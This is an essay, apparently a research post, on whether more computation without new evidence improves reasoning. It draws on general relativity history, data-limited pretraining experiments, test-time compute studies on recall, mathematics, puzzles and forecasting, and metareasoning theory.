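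General relativity is a good test of this, because Einstein developed it largely by thinking. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. A page in its online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, claims that Einstein's theory waited eight years for a test on new data. Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington then arranged for stars near the Sun to be photographed during the total eclipse of 29 May 1919, and found that the Sun's gravity bent the starlight as Einstein had predicted. According to the supplement, the wait did not delay science, because the orbit of Mercury had already shown that the theory was right.

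Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse, not eight. Eight years is roughly the time from 1911, when he first proposed using an eclipse to look for the bending of starlight, to the eclipse itself. His 1911 prediction came from an unfinished version of the theory and was about half the final figure of 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A good measurement in 1912 would have contradicted that prediction. He corrected the figure by working on the theory, without any new eclipse data.

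Mercury's orbit provides a better argument for general relativity. The planet's closest point to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and Newton's law left about 43 arcseconds per century of this shift unexplained after allowing for the pull of the other planets. General relativity gives 43, with nothing to adjust. The alternatives, such as an undiscovered planet or a small change to Newton's law, could be adjusted to fit. Suppose an alternative could equally easily have produced any figure from 0 to 100, and astronomers knew the true one to within one arcsecond either way. The alternative had a 1 in 50 chance of matching, so the match multiplies the odds in favour of relativity over that alternative by about 50.

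Einstein's 1915 calculation of Mercury's orbit changed the odds of general relativity because nobody had known what the existing measurements implied. Astronomers had made those measurements decades earlier, but their age makes no difference to an ideal reasoner.

Scientists are usually suspicious of support from evidence that was already known, since a theorist who knows the answer can keep adjusting a theory until it fits. The supplement calls the insistence on new observations a crutch for a civilisation that has trouble with bias and cheating. But an honest theorist has the same problem. Einstein's 1913 draft of his theory gave about 18 arcseconds for Mercury, and he later listed this failure among his reasons for abandoning the draft. Mercury's orbit had therefore helped him choose the final theory, which makes it a somewhat weaker test. Nobody had used the bending of starlight to choose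 the theory, so the eclipse was an independent check.

The measurements were also rough. The two sets of photographs that the astronomers relied on gave about 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds, although the supplement describes the results as agreeing precisely with Einstein. A third set gave about 0.9, close to the half-size prediction, but the astronomers set it aside because of problems with the instrument.

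Most of the case for relativity existed by the end of 1915, for anyone able to follow the mathematics. The eclipse strengthened it and persuaded many more people. This is evidence that scientists can be slow to accept what their data already imply. But the data came from generations of astronomers who had tracked Mercury with telescopes. Unlike three frames of an apple, those data happened to record an effect for which Newton's and Einstein's theories give different predictions.

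### More computing on the same text

Language models allow a more controlled test, because researchers can hold the text fixed and vary only the computing. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Each pass through the text is called an epoch. Extra epochs add no observations, so they count as computation. The loss is the same penalty that Xu and colleagues use (in different units), averaged over text the model has not seen.

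With an ordinary training method, extra computing soon stops helping. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of five sizes on different amounts of text, with up to 16 passes through the text. The second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as the same amount of new text. Each further pass was worth less, and after roughly four to ten passes a repeated token was worth on average half as much as a new one. For a fixed 500 million tokens, the loss on their fitted curves is lowest for a model with 164 million parameters (adjustable numbers) trained for 5.3 passes. A larger model or more passes would raise it. The best run takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or a few hours on one modern AI chip.

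*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much compute is worth using to train on a fixed set of text before the gains level off. It finds that rewording the text works better than repeating it for small models with little data, while repeating it works better for large models with more data.

The limit that Chai and Xiong found is specific to the method they used. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go on 200 million tokens of web text if computation were unlimited. The standard method behaved as it did for Chai and Xiong. With too many passes or too many parameters, the models overfitted, meaning they learned details of the training text that don't apply to other text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

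Kim and colleagues then made weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero and so discourages overfitting, about 30 times stronger than usual. The loss now fell steadily as the models grew. For a model with N billion parameters, it followed the curve

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

so even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43. They next trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters did better than this estimate for one infinitely large model. The table shows how the methods compare. Data efficiency is how many times more text the standard method would need to do equally well.

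| Method on 200 million tokens | Best loss (the last two extrapolated) | Data efficiency, measured | Data efficiency, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | – |
| One model, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Many models averaged | 3.17 | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The measured figures come from one model with 1.4 billion parameters and from a group of five such models. The 5.17 figure is for infinitely many infinitely large models, so it depends on the fitted curves holding far beyond the data.

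The loss falls by 0.58 in total. A 300-million-parameter model with strong weight decay reaches a loss of 3.57, which accounts for 0.18 of the fall and uses about the same order of computing as the standard method. Growing a single model without limit would lower the loss by another 0.14, and averaging many such models would lower it by a further 0.26. About a third of the gain therefore comes mainly from a better method. The rest comes from more computing, which helped only because the better methods stopped it from doing harm.

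The curves also suggest how much the amount of text limits the result. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated that the loss for every method approaches about 1.9 as the text grows without limit. If so, unlimited computation on 200 million tokens closes just under a third of the gap between 3.75 and 1.9, and only more text can close the rest with these methods. Each estimate above is a limit for one way of learning, and someone may find a better one. The information ceiling must be at least as good as the best of these estimates.

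### The Slowrun contest

In February 2026, Q Labs, an AI research group, started a contest to learn as much as possible from 100 million tokens of web text. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) lists the rules and successive records. The lowest loss wins, and separate tracks limit computing to 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A fourth, nearly unlimited track allows up to 64 chips for a week. Because the one-hour track holds computing almost constant, its records show what better methods achieve without more computing.

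| Entry | Machine-hours | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First baseline, one model | 0.8 | 3.402 |
| Eight copies of the baseline, averaged | 6.7 | 3.264 |
| Best one-hour entry, 26 April | 1.0 | 3.195 |
| Best two-hour entry, 4 May | 2.0 | 3.144 |
| Best unlimited entry, 23 April | 272 | 3.001 |

In two months, contestants cut the loss on the one-hour track by 0.207 while increasing the training time by about a quarter. They did it with many small changes, such as shuffling the text between passes, changing how the layers of the network connect, and averaging the parameters from several points in training. The best one-hour model now beats the group of eight baseline models, which used almost seven times as much computing.

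The best unlimited entry used about 280 times as much computing as the best one-hour entry and took off another 0.194, or roughly 0.024 for each doubling. By this count, methods and computing each contributed about half of the total gain of 0.401. The split is approximate because the two entries used different methods, and some methods (such as training each model to imitate the one before it) make sense only with enough computing for many models.

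Mandal, Berman and colleagues at Q Labs later described a more efficient way to use a large computing budget (*q0*, 2026). They save many versions of a model during one long training run and average the versions' predictions, instead of training every model from scratch. Each version after the first few learns partly from the text and partly from the predictions of the version before it. They use a small set of held-out text to decide how much weight each version gets in the average.

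They compared this with eight separately trained models, using 256 passes through the text in total for each method. The new method lowered the loss from 3.048 to 3.003, and raising the total to 960 passes lowered it only to 2.987. Switching methods thus reduced the loss almost three times as much as nearly quadrupling the number of passes, although each pass of the new method took slightly more computation. Data efficiency was about 10 times that of a simple reference model for the separate models, 12 times for the new method and 12.9 times with 960 passes. Average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of general and scientific knowledge rose from 64.4% to 66.0%, but the uncertainty on each score was about one percentage point.

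These gains took a great deal of computing. Q Labs estimates that one hour on its standard machine is about 100 times the computing needed for one pass with the reference model. The best unlimited entry therefore used about 27,000 times as much computing as that single pass, and its loss was close to the one that Mandal and colleagues equate with twelve times the data. Even with all the improvements in method, each tenfold increase in computing helped a little less than doubling the text would have.

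A model's own output can help train a better model. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on the original text plus the generated text. The new model clearly outperformed the old one without any outside information. Mandal and colleagues also found a gain when each version learned from its predecessor, and removing that step raised their loss from 3.003 to 3.028. They suggest that a model's probabilities for the wrong answers are useful because they show which words are similar. These results don't break the data processing inequality because, as with decryption, the information was already there. The original text implies these similarities, but one pass of ordinary training makes poor use of them.

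The experiments show that standard methods left a large part of their data unused, at least at this scale. Leading AI companies train on thousands of times more text, and the claim that the same savings apply there is an extrapolation. Lower loss means that a model better predicts the same kind of text, which doesn't show whether it could find a new law of nature in old records.

### Models trained on old text

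A direct test would give a model everything people had written before a discovery and see whether it could make the discovery. A few projects have tried versions of this. Hla's pre-1900 model and Talkie are language models trained only on old text, so that people can ask them about later physics. Text from before 1900 is a good starting point for relativity because it includes the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit and Riemann's geometry.

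These models are small, so their failures are hard to interpret. A model that struggles with the physics of its own period would not find relativity even if the evidence for it were overwhelming, so we could not infer from its failure what a stronger mind could find in the same books. Making the model larger is not a simple remedy, because much less text survives from before 1900 than today's large models use, and a large model trained on little text overfits. Strong weight decay and averaged models might reduce the overfitting.

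A success would be hard to interpret too. An old book may have a modern introduction, or a newer book may have the wrong date, and a few pages of newer text could give a model the answer. The person asking the questions also knows the answer and may hint at it, for example by asking whether gravity could bend space. Even without a hint, a model that mentioned curved space among dozens of other ideas would only have suggested the hypothesis. To match Einstein, it would have to calculate the 43 arcseconds and recognise what they meant.

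## Do AI models improve when they think longer without new information?

Varying how long a finished model works on each question is an easier way to study long thinking than training a model on old text, which is slow. Test-time compute is the computation an AI model uses to answer a question after training. In most recent models, it goes largely into reasoning tokens, which are working notes the model writes before its answer. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high, and a higher level usually produces longer notes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 added a level called "max", at which the Sol version wrote about 15,000 tokens per task on the company's tests.

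Raising an AI model's effort setting is the nearest available experiment to thinking longer with fixed information. Training sets the model's parameters, and they don't change while it answers, so a model without a search tool has only the question and what its parameters retain. In that case, a higher setting adds thinking without adding evidence. The experiment isn't perfect, because a higher setting can also change how often the model attempts an answer.

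### Recalling facts

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 models more thinking time on three sets of factual questions, with no access to outside sources. SimpleQA covers single obscure facts, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric contains questions people might type into a search engine. FRAMES questions require combining several facts, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"

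The researchers made six models think longer by raising their effort level, and three others (two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 4) by raising their budget of thinking tokens. For the remaining five, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". Another model graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and it disagreed with human graders in 2 of 300 cases.

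For most models, accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, with almost the same accuracy on all three tests. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 percentage points between low and medium effort. At high effort their reasoning more than doubled in length, but they gained nothing more. Claude Sonnet 4 thought for nearly three times as long and gained less than two points.

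The clearest exceptions were the Gemini 2.5 models, which gained over six points on SimpleQA as their reasoning budget rose from 256 tokens to 1,024. A budget of 256 often cut them off before they finished reasoning. Doubling the budget to 2,048 brought no further gain.

The first few hundred tokens can be worth a great deal, as a comparison with thinking switched off (or nearly off, for GPT-5) shows:

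| Model | Test | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with 450–750 tokens of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 20.1% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | FRAMES | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SimpleQA | 23.0% | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | FRAMES | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | FRAMES | 8.6% | 18.3% |

GPT-5 improved partly by answering more often, since without thinking it declined three-quarters of the FRAMES questions. It also became more accurate when it did answer, and on SimpleQA it was right on 45% of the questions it attempted without thinking and 74% with thinking. GPT-5 evidently knew many facts that it could recall only by thinking, and a little thinking was enough to recall most of the facts that any amount would. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, seems to have had few such facts to recall on SimpleQA. It did better on FRAMES, where thinking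 can also help to combine facts.

### More false answers

While accuracy stayed flat, false answers often became more common. When reasoning effort was raised from low to high on SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered falsely rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Zhao and colleagues traced most of the increase to questions the model had declined to answer at lower effort. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, these questions accounted for 95% of the new false answers.

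When false answers became less common, it was usually because the models declined to answer more often. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers at high effort, but 93% of those that disappeared on SimpleQA were replaced by "I don't know". Longer thinking changed how often these models answered, with little effect on their factual knowledge. When the researchers used a prompt that didn't invite the models to decline, the accuracy of GPT-5 and o3-mini still barely changed with longer thinking.

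One published transcript shows how a model can move from doubt to a confident mistake. The question was in which year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered several years, leaned toward 2012 and declined to answer. At high effort, it tried 2008 and 2004, then settled on 2005. It claimed to recall his name in the society's 2005 list and made up an entry on his CV, becoming more certain each time. The correct year is 1993, which the model had ruled out early on by asserting that the society named its first fellows in 2001.

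The researchers call this confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. For example, suppose a reasoner thinks a guess is as likely to be right as wrong, then treats each restatement of the guess as new evidence that doubles the odds in its favour. After five restatements, the reasoner puts the odds at 32 to 1 without having learned anything.

In another case, the model probably had the information it needed but discarded it. The question asked for the main villain of a game that the makers of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. The answer is Handsome Jack, from *Borderlands 2*, which came out in 2012, while *Wonderlands* came out in 2022. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b assumed that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024 and searched for a game from 2014. Late in its notes it mentioned both 2012 and 2022, but it dismissed the idea and answered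 "The Ark".

Zhao and colleagues also report that wrong answers appear proportionally earlier in longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort reasoning was over eight times longer, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens than it did at low effort. The model still spent a much larger share of its high-effort reasoning on an answer it had already proposed.

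Separate attempts can't build on one another's mistakes in this way. When the researchers had models answer each question 15 times independently and took the majority answer, false answers fell for all five models tested, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for one small model. Accuracy again changed little. The extra computation helped mostly by leading the models to decline more often when they would otherwise have answered wrongly.

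### What a fixed model can add by computing

Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy by applying the data processing inequality to a trained model. Let A be the true answer to a question, M the model, T the transcript of everything the model generates while working on the question, and R its final answer. Then

I(A;R) ≤ I(A;T) ≤ I(A;M)

Suppose a model is asked for a stranger's birthday. The true date can influence what the model writes only through the text it was trained on. Each new piece of text depends only on the model and the text before it, so thinking longer can't add any information about the birthday that the model lacks. This holds for one long chain of reasoning, for many separate attempts, and for methods that examine the model's own probabilities.

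By Fano's inequality, if a question has m equally likely answers,

P(correct) ≤ ( I(A;M) + 1 ) / log₂ m

For a birthday, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. The formula then gives an upper limit of 12% on how often a model with no information about the date can be right. This limit is very loose, since such a model can actually be right only 1 time in 365, or 0.3%. If the model knows the month, the limit rises to 54%, while the best possible guess is right about 3% of the time.

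The limit on accuracy also sets a minimum share of false answers. Every answer is either right or wrong, so that minimum is the share of questions answered minus the limit. A model that has no information about a set of birthdays but answers 60% of the questions must be wrong on at least 48% of all the questions. In the experiments, models answered more often when they thought longer. The theorem doesn't predict this, and the researchers leave its cause open.

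I(A;M) is hard to measure for a real model, so the theorem alone can't show that a model has reached its ceiling. The theorem also assumes that the answers are arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where knowing one gives no clue to another, and many questions aren't like that. The researchers distinguish questions where the model lacks the information from questions where it has the information but hasn't worked out the answer. More computing can help only with the second kind.

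In a test of GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of puzzles about hard-to-find facts, more thinking with a search tool raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut false answers from 17% to 8%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of false answers by over 10 percentage points.

The ceiling in the theorem applies to the trained model and is lower than the ceiling for its training text, because training also processes the text and, as the last section described, ordinary training leaves much of its information unused. A fact that appeared once in a billion pages may have left no trace in the parameters, in which case thinking longer would not recover it. A mind that could reread its training text would not have this problem, so the flat curves on SimpleQA probably underestimate what long thought could recover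 from the same evidence.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Even when thinking longer uses up nothing of value, it is guaranteed to do no harm on average only if the reasoner can trust its own later beliefs. A model whose reasoning leads it to false dates doesn't meet that condition.

Zhao and colleagues review several other studies in which more reasoning did harm. Gema and colleagues (2025) called this pattern inverse scaling in test-time compute. They found that longer reasoning can strengthen a model's bad habits, such as attending to irrelevant details. In one of their simplest questions, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, given an irrelevant probability about the varieties, and asked how many fruits there are. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found that too much internal reasoning makes models less effective at tasks that require actions, where a model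 may deliberate instead of quickly checking its environment.

Wu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, partly because errors accumulate. If each step of an argument has a 1% chance of introducing an uncorrected mistake, a 20-step argument is sound 82% of the time and a 200-step argument only 13% of the time. Splitting a hard problem into more steps makes each one easier, but past some point the added chances of error outweigh that benefit. A reasoner that checks its steps can take many more of them before accuracy falls, and in some fields checking takes little work.

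### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case where the answer follows from information the reasoner already has, without new observations of the world. A computer can also check each step of a proof. AI systems have recently found results that mathematicians had missed for decades. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which claims that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be undone by another, and credited its discovery to Claude Fable 5.

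Such announcements are poor evidence about the returns to thinking, because failures and costs often go unreported. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, built a test that fixes both problems. Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website that collects the questions of the prolific twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 conjectures still open in August 2026 that he judged especially interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

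The model's information is nearly as fixed as in a closed-book test, because it has no network access, only mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. The collection may not matter much, since adding it made no difference to accuracy in an earlier test on other open conjectures. This suggests that the models in that test were limited more by ideas or computing than by access to published facts.

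Of the first five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tried, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) and the others solved none. These scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating the argument into Lean.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Besides the scored runs, the page includes Epoch's unscored attempts with larger budgets or different set-ups, and outside solutions found with or without AI. OpenAI solved many of the problems that month in a single release of over 700 proofs. So at least some of the problems beyond reach at $300 were solvable without new observations. But the solutions came from different systems under different conditions, so the rise from 2 to 17 doesn't measure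 the effect of extra spending. Measuring it would require running one model on all 68 problems at $300, $3,000 and $30,000.

Extra computing might still never settle some of them, because Lean's axioms may allow neither a proof nor a disproof.

### Puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC puzzles come close to the same condition. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task in the second version was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. The examples therefore contain enough information for an ordinary person to find the rule, so a model that fails does not lack information. Scores on these tests rise with thinking time, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the typical curve as levelling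 off.

The third version is interactive. The model plays a small game without instructions and has to discover the rules by acting, so every move gives it a new observation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at each effort level for two harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

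| Effort | Score, standard harness | Cost of the run | Score, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the score rose steadily from low effort to max, though a little thinking did worse than none. The highest effort also cost the least, perhaps because the model wasted fewer moves when it thought harder about each one. With the other harness, the score was almost perfect at every level, so more effort could make little difference.

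This comparison is a reason for caution when interpreting scores at different effort levels. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar change for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about three times as high with fewer output tokens once it could keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI also found that the model thought less per action when it remembered more. Some of the thinking that raises scores in the standard harness may therefore reconstruct conclusions that the model had already reached and lost.

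### Forecasting

Extra thinking helps more with forecasting than with recalling a birthday, but less than with proving a theorem. Part of a forecast follows from known facts, such as polls and schedules, which careful thought can combine better. The rest depends on events that the evidence doesn't determine.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from late December 2025 to the end of March 2026 to AI agents whose training had ended earlier. The agents forecast the answers to 330 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Nepal. They could search about 7.1 million articles at the start, and about 244,000 more arrived over the 88 simulated days. GPT-5.5 did best, with its top answer right on 25% of the questions.

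The researchers ran GPT-5.5 at five effort levels. Accuracy improved up to "high" but no further at "extra high". The model's probabilities also became much better than they were with no reasoning. But at high effort the model made many more tool calls than at lower levels, so it was reading more as well as thinking more. The archive it searched also grew every day, and the model could revise its forecasts as news came in, so the searches can't be counted as just more thinking about evidence it already had.

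In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort but gave it no new articles after the first day. Its final accuracy was 17.9%, compared with 24.8% when it kept receiving articles. Over the simulated weeks, it continued to revise its forecasts and became increasingly confident.

The scoring rule penalises overconfidence. For each question it takes 1 and subtracts the squared error in each probability, which gives 1 for complete confidence in the right answer, 0 for no forecast and −1 for complete confidence in a wrong one. A forecaster whose top answer is right 18% of the time scores about 0.03 per question on average by giving that answer an 18% chance. Giving it a 50% chance scores about −0.07, which is worse than making no forecast. GPT-5.5 ended the experiment with a negative score. The researchers noticed a related habit in other runs, where agents treated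 the reasons in their old notes as established facts.

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) separated thinking from information more cleanly in *WorldReasoner*. They gave six models up to 120 forecasting questions each and left out any question that opened before the model's training ended. GPT-5.4 scored 69% without this filter and 53% with it. Averaged over the models, forecasts from memory alone were right 58.7% of the time, compared with 56.6% when the models also had to build a diagram of causes and effects from memory. This difference is small enough to be chance, and three of the six models did slightly better with the diagram. Accuracy rose to 68.8% when the models had a search tool limited to articles from before the forecast date.

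Adding structure to the model's thinking therefore produced no measurable gain, while adding evidence gained ten points. Drawing a diagram is only one way to think more, though, and Chi and colleagues didn't vary the models' effort. When the models could search, accuracy fell to 64.4% with the diagram, although the diagrams captured more of the events that turned out to matter.

### A cleaner test

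A cleaner forecasting test could combine the two designs. For each question, researchers would give the model the same articles at every effort level and remove the search tool. The questions would have to concern events after the model's training, and the model would learn no outcomes until the test ended. Any change in the score would then come from the amount of thinking. The harness would also need to preserve the model's reasoning, so that extra effort didn't go into recovering lost work.

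Such a test should require a probability for every question and score it with a rule like the one in *FutureSim*. Otherwise a model can raise its accuracy by guessing more, or appear more truthful by declining more. The test should also report results separately for each kind of question, because an average over birthdays, forecasts and proofs could show almost any curve, depending on how many of each it included.

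These experiments would need to cover a much wider range of thinking time to show what a million-fold speed-up would do. In most of them, the longest reasoning was 8 to 20 times the shortest, which is three or four doublings, while a million-fold increase is about twenty. This hardly matters for arbitrary facts, since the limit applies however long the model thinks. For proofs and forecasts, performance that doesn't improve over the last doubling may show only that this model, reasoning in this way, has run out of useful things to try.

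Newer models may also try better approaches. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models, all from 2025. Later models that check their work better might avoid much of the confirmation bias and still gain little accuracy on obscure facts. This seems plausible because, when the researchers used repeated independent attempts, false answers fell but accuracy mostly stayed the same.

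## Can a reasoner tell when further thinking has stopped paying?

Every stopping rule described so far needs a forecast of how much more thinking would gain. In the planning example, the reasoner had a perfect forecast because it knew how likely each run was to succeed and how far each result would move its estimate. Real reasoners seldom have one. When gpt-oss-20b was asked what year John Mylopoulos became an AAAI fellow, it did better by declining after a little thought than by thinking at length, and it evidently didn't predict this.

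### Deciding how long to decide

Making the forecast takes thought too. The reasoner should therefore ration the thought it spends on the forecast, then the thought it spends on that rationing, and so on without end. The economist John Conlisk put this regress in symbols in a 1996 survey. If thinking uses limited resources, a reasoner with a problem P also faces a second problem, F(P), which is how to solve P economically. F(P) is usually harder than P, so the reasoner needs to solve it economically too, and that is a third problem, F(F(P)).

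Barton Lipman, another economist, showed in 1991 that under certain conditions the sequence has a limit. One enlarged set contains the actions, the ways of choosing an action, the ways of choosing among those, and so on, and a single best choice from this set settles every level. The idea of a best choice that takes into account all the time and effort spent thinking is therefore consistent. But the proof doesn't help a reasoner find that choice, because searching the enlarged set is harder than any of the problems in it.

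In practice, the stakes often shrink from one level to the next. The company in the contract example gains 3 by running a simulation that costs 2, so it can lose at most 3 by wrongly skipping it. An engineer who spends more than 3 deciding whether to run it wastes money whatever the answer. A level or two higher, a quick guess is enough. But the stakes don't always shrink. Choosing which of a thousand research projects to think about may matter far more than deciding how long to spend on any one of them.

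Even the first level can be very hard. In 2003, the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm studied three simple kinds of metareasoning: dividing time among several programs that work on different problems, choosing which of several actions to investigate, and choosing a few investigations to learn the state of the world. They proved that the first is NP-complete, which means that every known method for solving all cases can require explosively more work as the problem gets larger. The second is at least as hard, even when investigating each action is very simple, and the third is probably harder.

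Suppose a reasoner has ten hours and three problems, each of which earns points only when finished. One takes six hours and earns 10 points. The other two each take five hours and earn 7 points. The first earns the most per hour, but finishing it leaves four hours, which is too little time for either of the others. The best plan is to skip it and solve the other two, for 14 points. With 40 problems there are about a trillion possible selections, and a reasoner that checked them all would need to be about a million times faster to handle 60 problems in the same time.

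These proofs concern the worst cases. When returns diminish smoothly, Dean and Boddy's slope rule divides the time well. For all-or-nothing problems like the three above, the reasoner can fill its time with problems in order of value per hour, highest first, then compare their total value with that of the most valuable single problem that fits, and choose whichever is larger. This takes little computation, even when finding the best plan is infeasible, and always achieves at least half of the best possible total.

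### Ending the regress

A reasoner can avoid an endless regress of planning by making its top-level decision take a small, fixed amount of time. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) divides a reasoner's time into three parts: working on the problem, planning how to work on it, and deciding how to split time between the other two. If the third part is a formula that takes constant time, the reasoner doesn't need a fourth part to decide how long to spend on it.

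In their simplest case there is nothing to plan except when to stop. The answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds of work, and each second of delay loses c. The best time to stop is

t* = ln(k/c) / k

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the reasoner should work for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If the delay penalty c doubles, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02. With the original c, using the formula takes a hundredth of a second and lowers the net value by 0.0004. If it took six seconds, the delay would use up the whole gain, and the reasoner should answer at once.

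Planning can also make the work itself faster. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds without planning and 100/(1 + p) seconds after p seconds of planning. The best planning time is 9 seconds by the rule Dean and Boddy's robot used to decide when to stop planning, and the job then takes 10 seconds.

This assumes that the reasoner knows k, the speed at which its answer improves. If k is really 0.03 and the reasoner believes it is 0.1, it works for 9.16 seconds and ends up with −0.13, when an immediate answer would have given it 0. The formula ends the regress, but the reasoner still needs a way to forecast how fast its answer will improve.

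A reasoner can learn from practice when further thinking is no longer worthwhile. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) trained a program to weigh two limits on a computation's value, the one-step value and the value of perfect information, against its cost. In one test, the program predicted which of two outcomes would occur, earning 1 if it was right and losing 1 if it was wrong. Before predicting, it could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, each at a cost. The problem was small enough for the researchers to compute the optimal policy exactly.

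The learned policy came within 5.19% of optimal at every penalty they tried for gathering evidence. Wherever the optimal policy gathered more than one piece of evidence, the learned one beat the one-step rule by 7% to 36%. Training took 500 rounds of adjustment with 2,500 practice problems each, or 1.25 million problems in all. A reasoner needs this training only once, and afterwards each decision about whether to continue takes only a little arithmetic. But the weights suit the problems it practised on, and a mind that meets a new kind of problem has had no such practice.

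Bounded optimality moves the regress from the reasoner to its designer, who searches in advance for the best program. But that search also takes time, and someone has to decide when to stop it.

### When free thinking does harm

If thinking cost nothing, a reasoner might not need to know when to stop, since extra thought would at worst be useless. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers a reasoner's expected result supports this. Let e be what the reasoner might observe and μᵢ(e) the value it would then expect from option i. Then

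𝔼[ maxᵢ μᵢ(e) ] ≥ maxᵢ 𝔼[ μᵢ(e) ] = maxᵢ μᵢ

On the left, the reasoner looks and then chooses. In the middle, it commits to one option and then looks. On the right, it chooses without looking. The middle and the right are equal because, as with the company's simulation, the possible new estimates average out to the old one.

The theorem covers a computation, with e as the result of a thinking step, if each part of the formula still holds. The step must be free, including the time it takes. The options and their payoffs must stay the same whether or not the reasoner thinks. As in Skyrms's version of the proof, the reasoner must also be right to trust its later estimates.

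A bias breaks the last condition. Suppose the company's engineers favour the risky contract. They stop if the first simulation returns 60, but if it returns 30, they adjust an assumption and run it again. Each adjusted run has a 10% chance of wrongly returning 60. When one does, they sign the risky contract, which is really worth 30.

| Reruns the engineers allow themselves | Chance of overturning a correct result of 30 | Company's expected payoff |
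|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55 |
| 5 | 41% | 50.9 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 45.1 |

Signing the safe contract without running any simulations would pay 50. A faster computer makes these engineers worse off, because the cost of a rerun was the only thing that made them stop simulating.

Other people's reactions can violate the condition that the options stay the same. Suppose a used machine is worth either 0 or 100 to its seller, with equal probability, and 20 more to a buyer. Either of them could work out which from years of service records, but neither has time to go through them. They agree on a price of 60, and each gains 10 on average.

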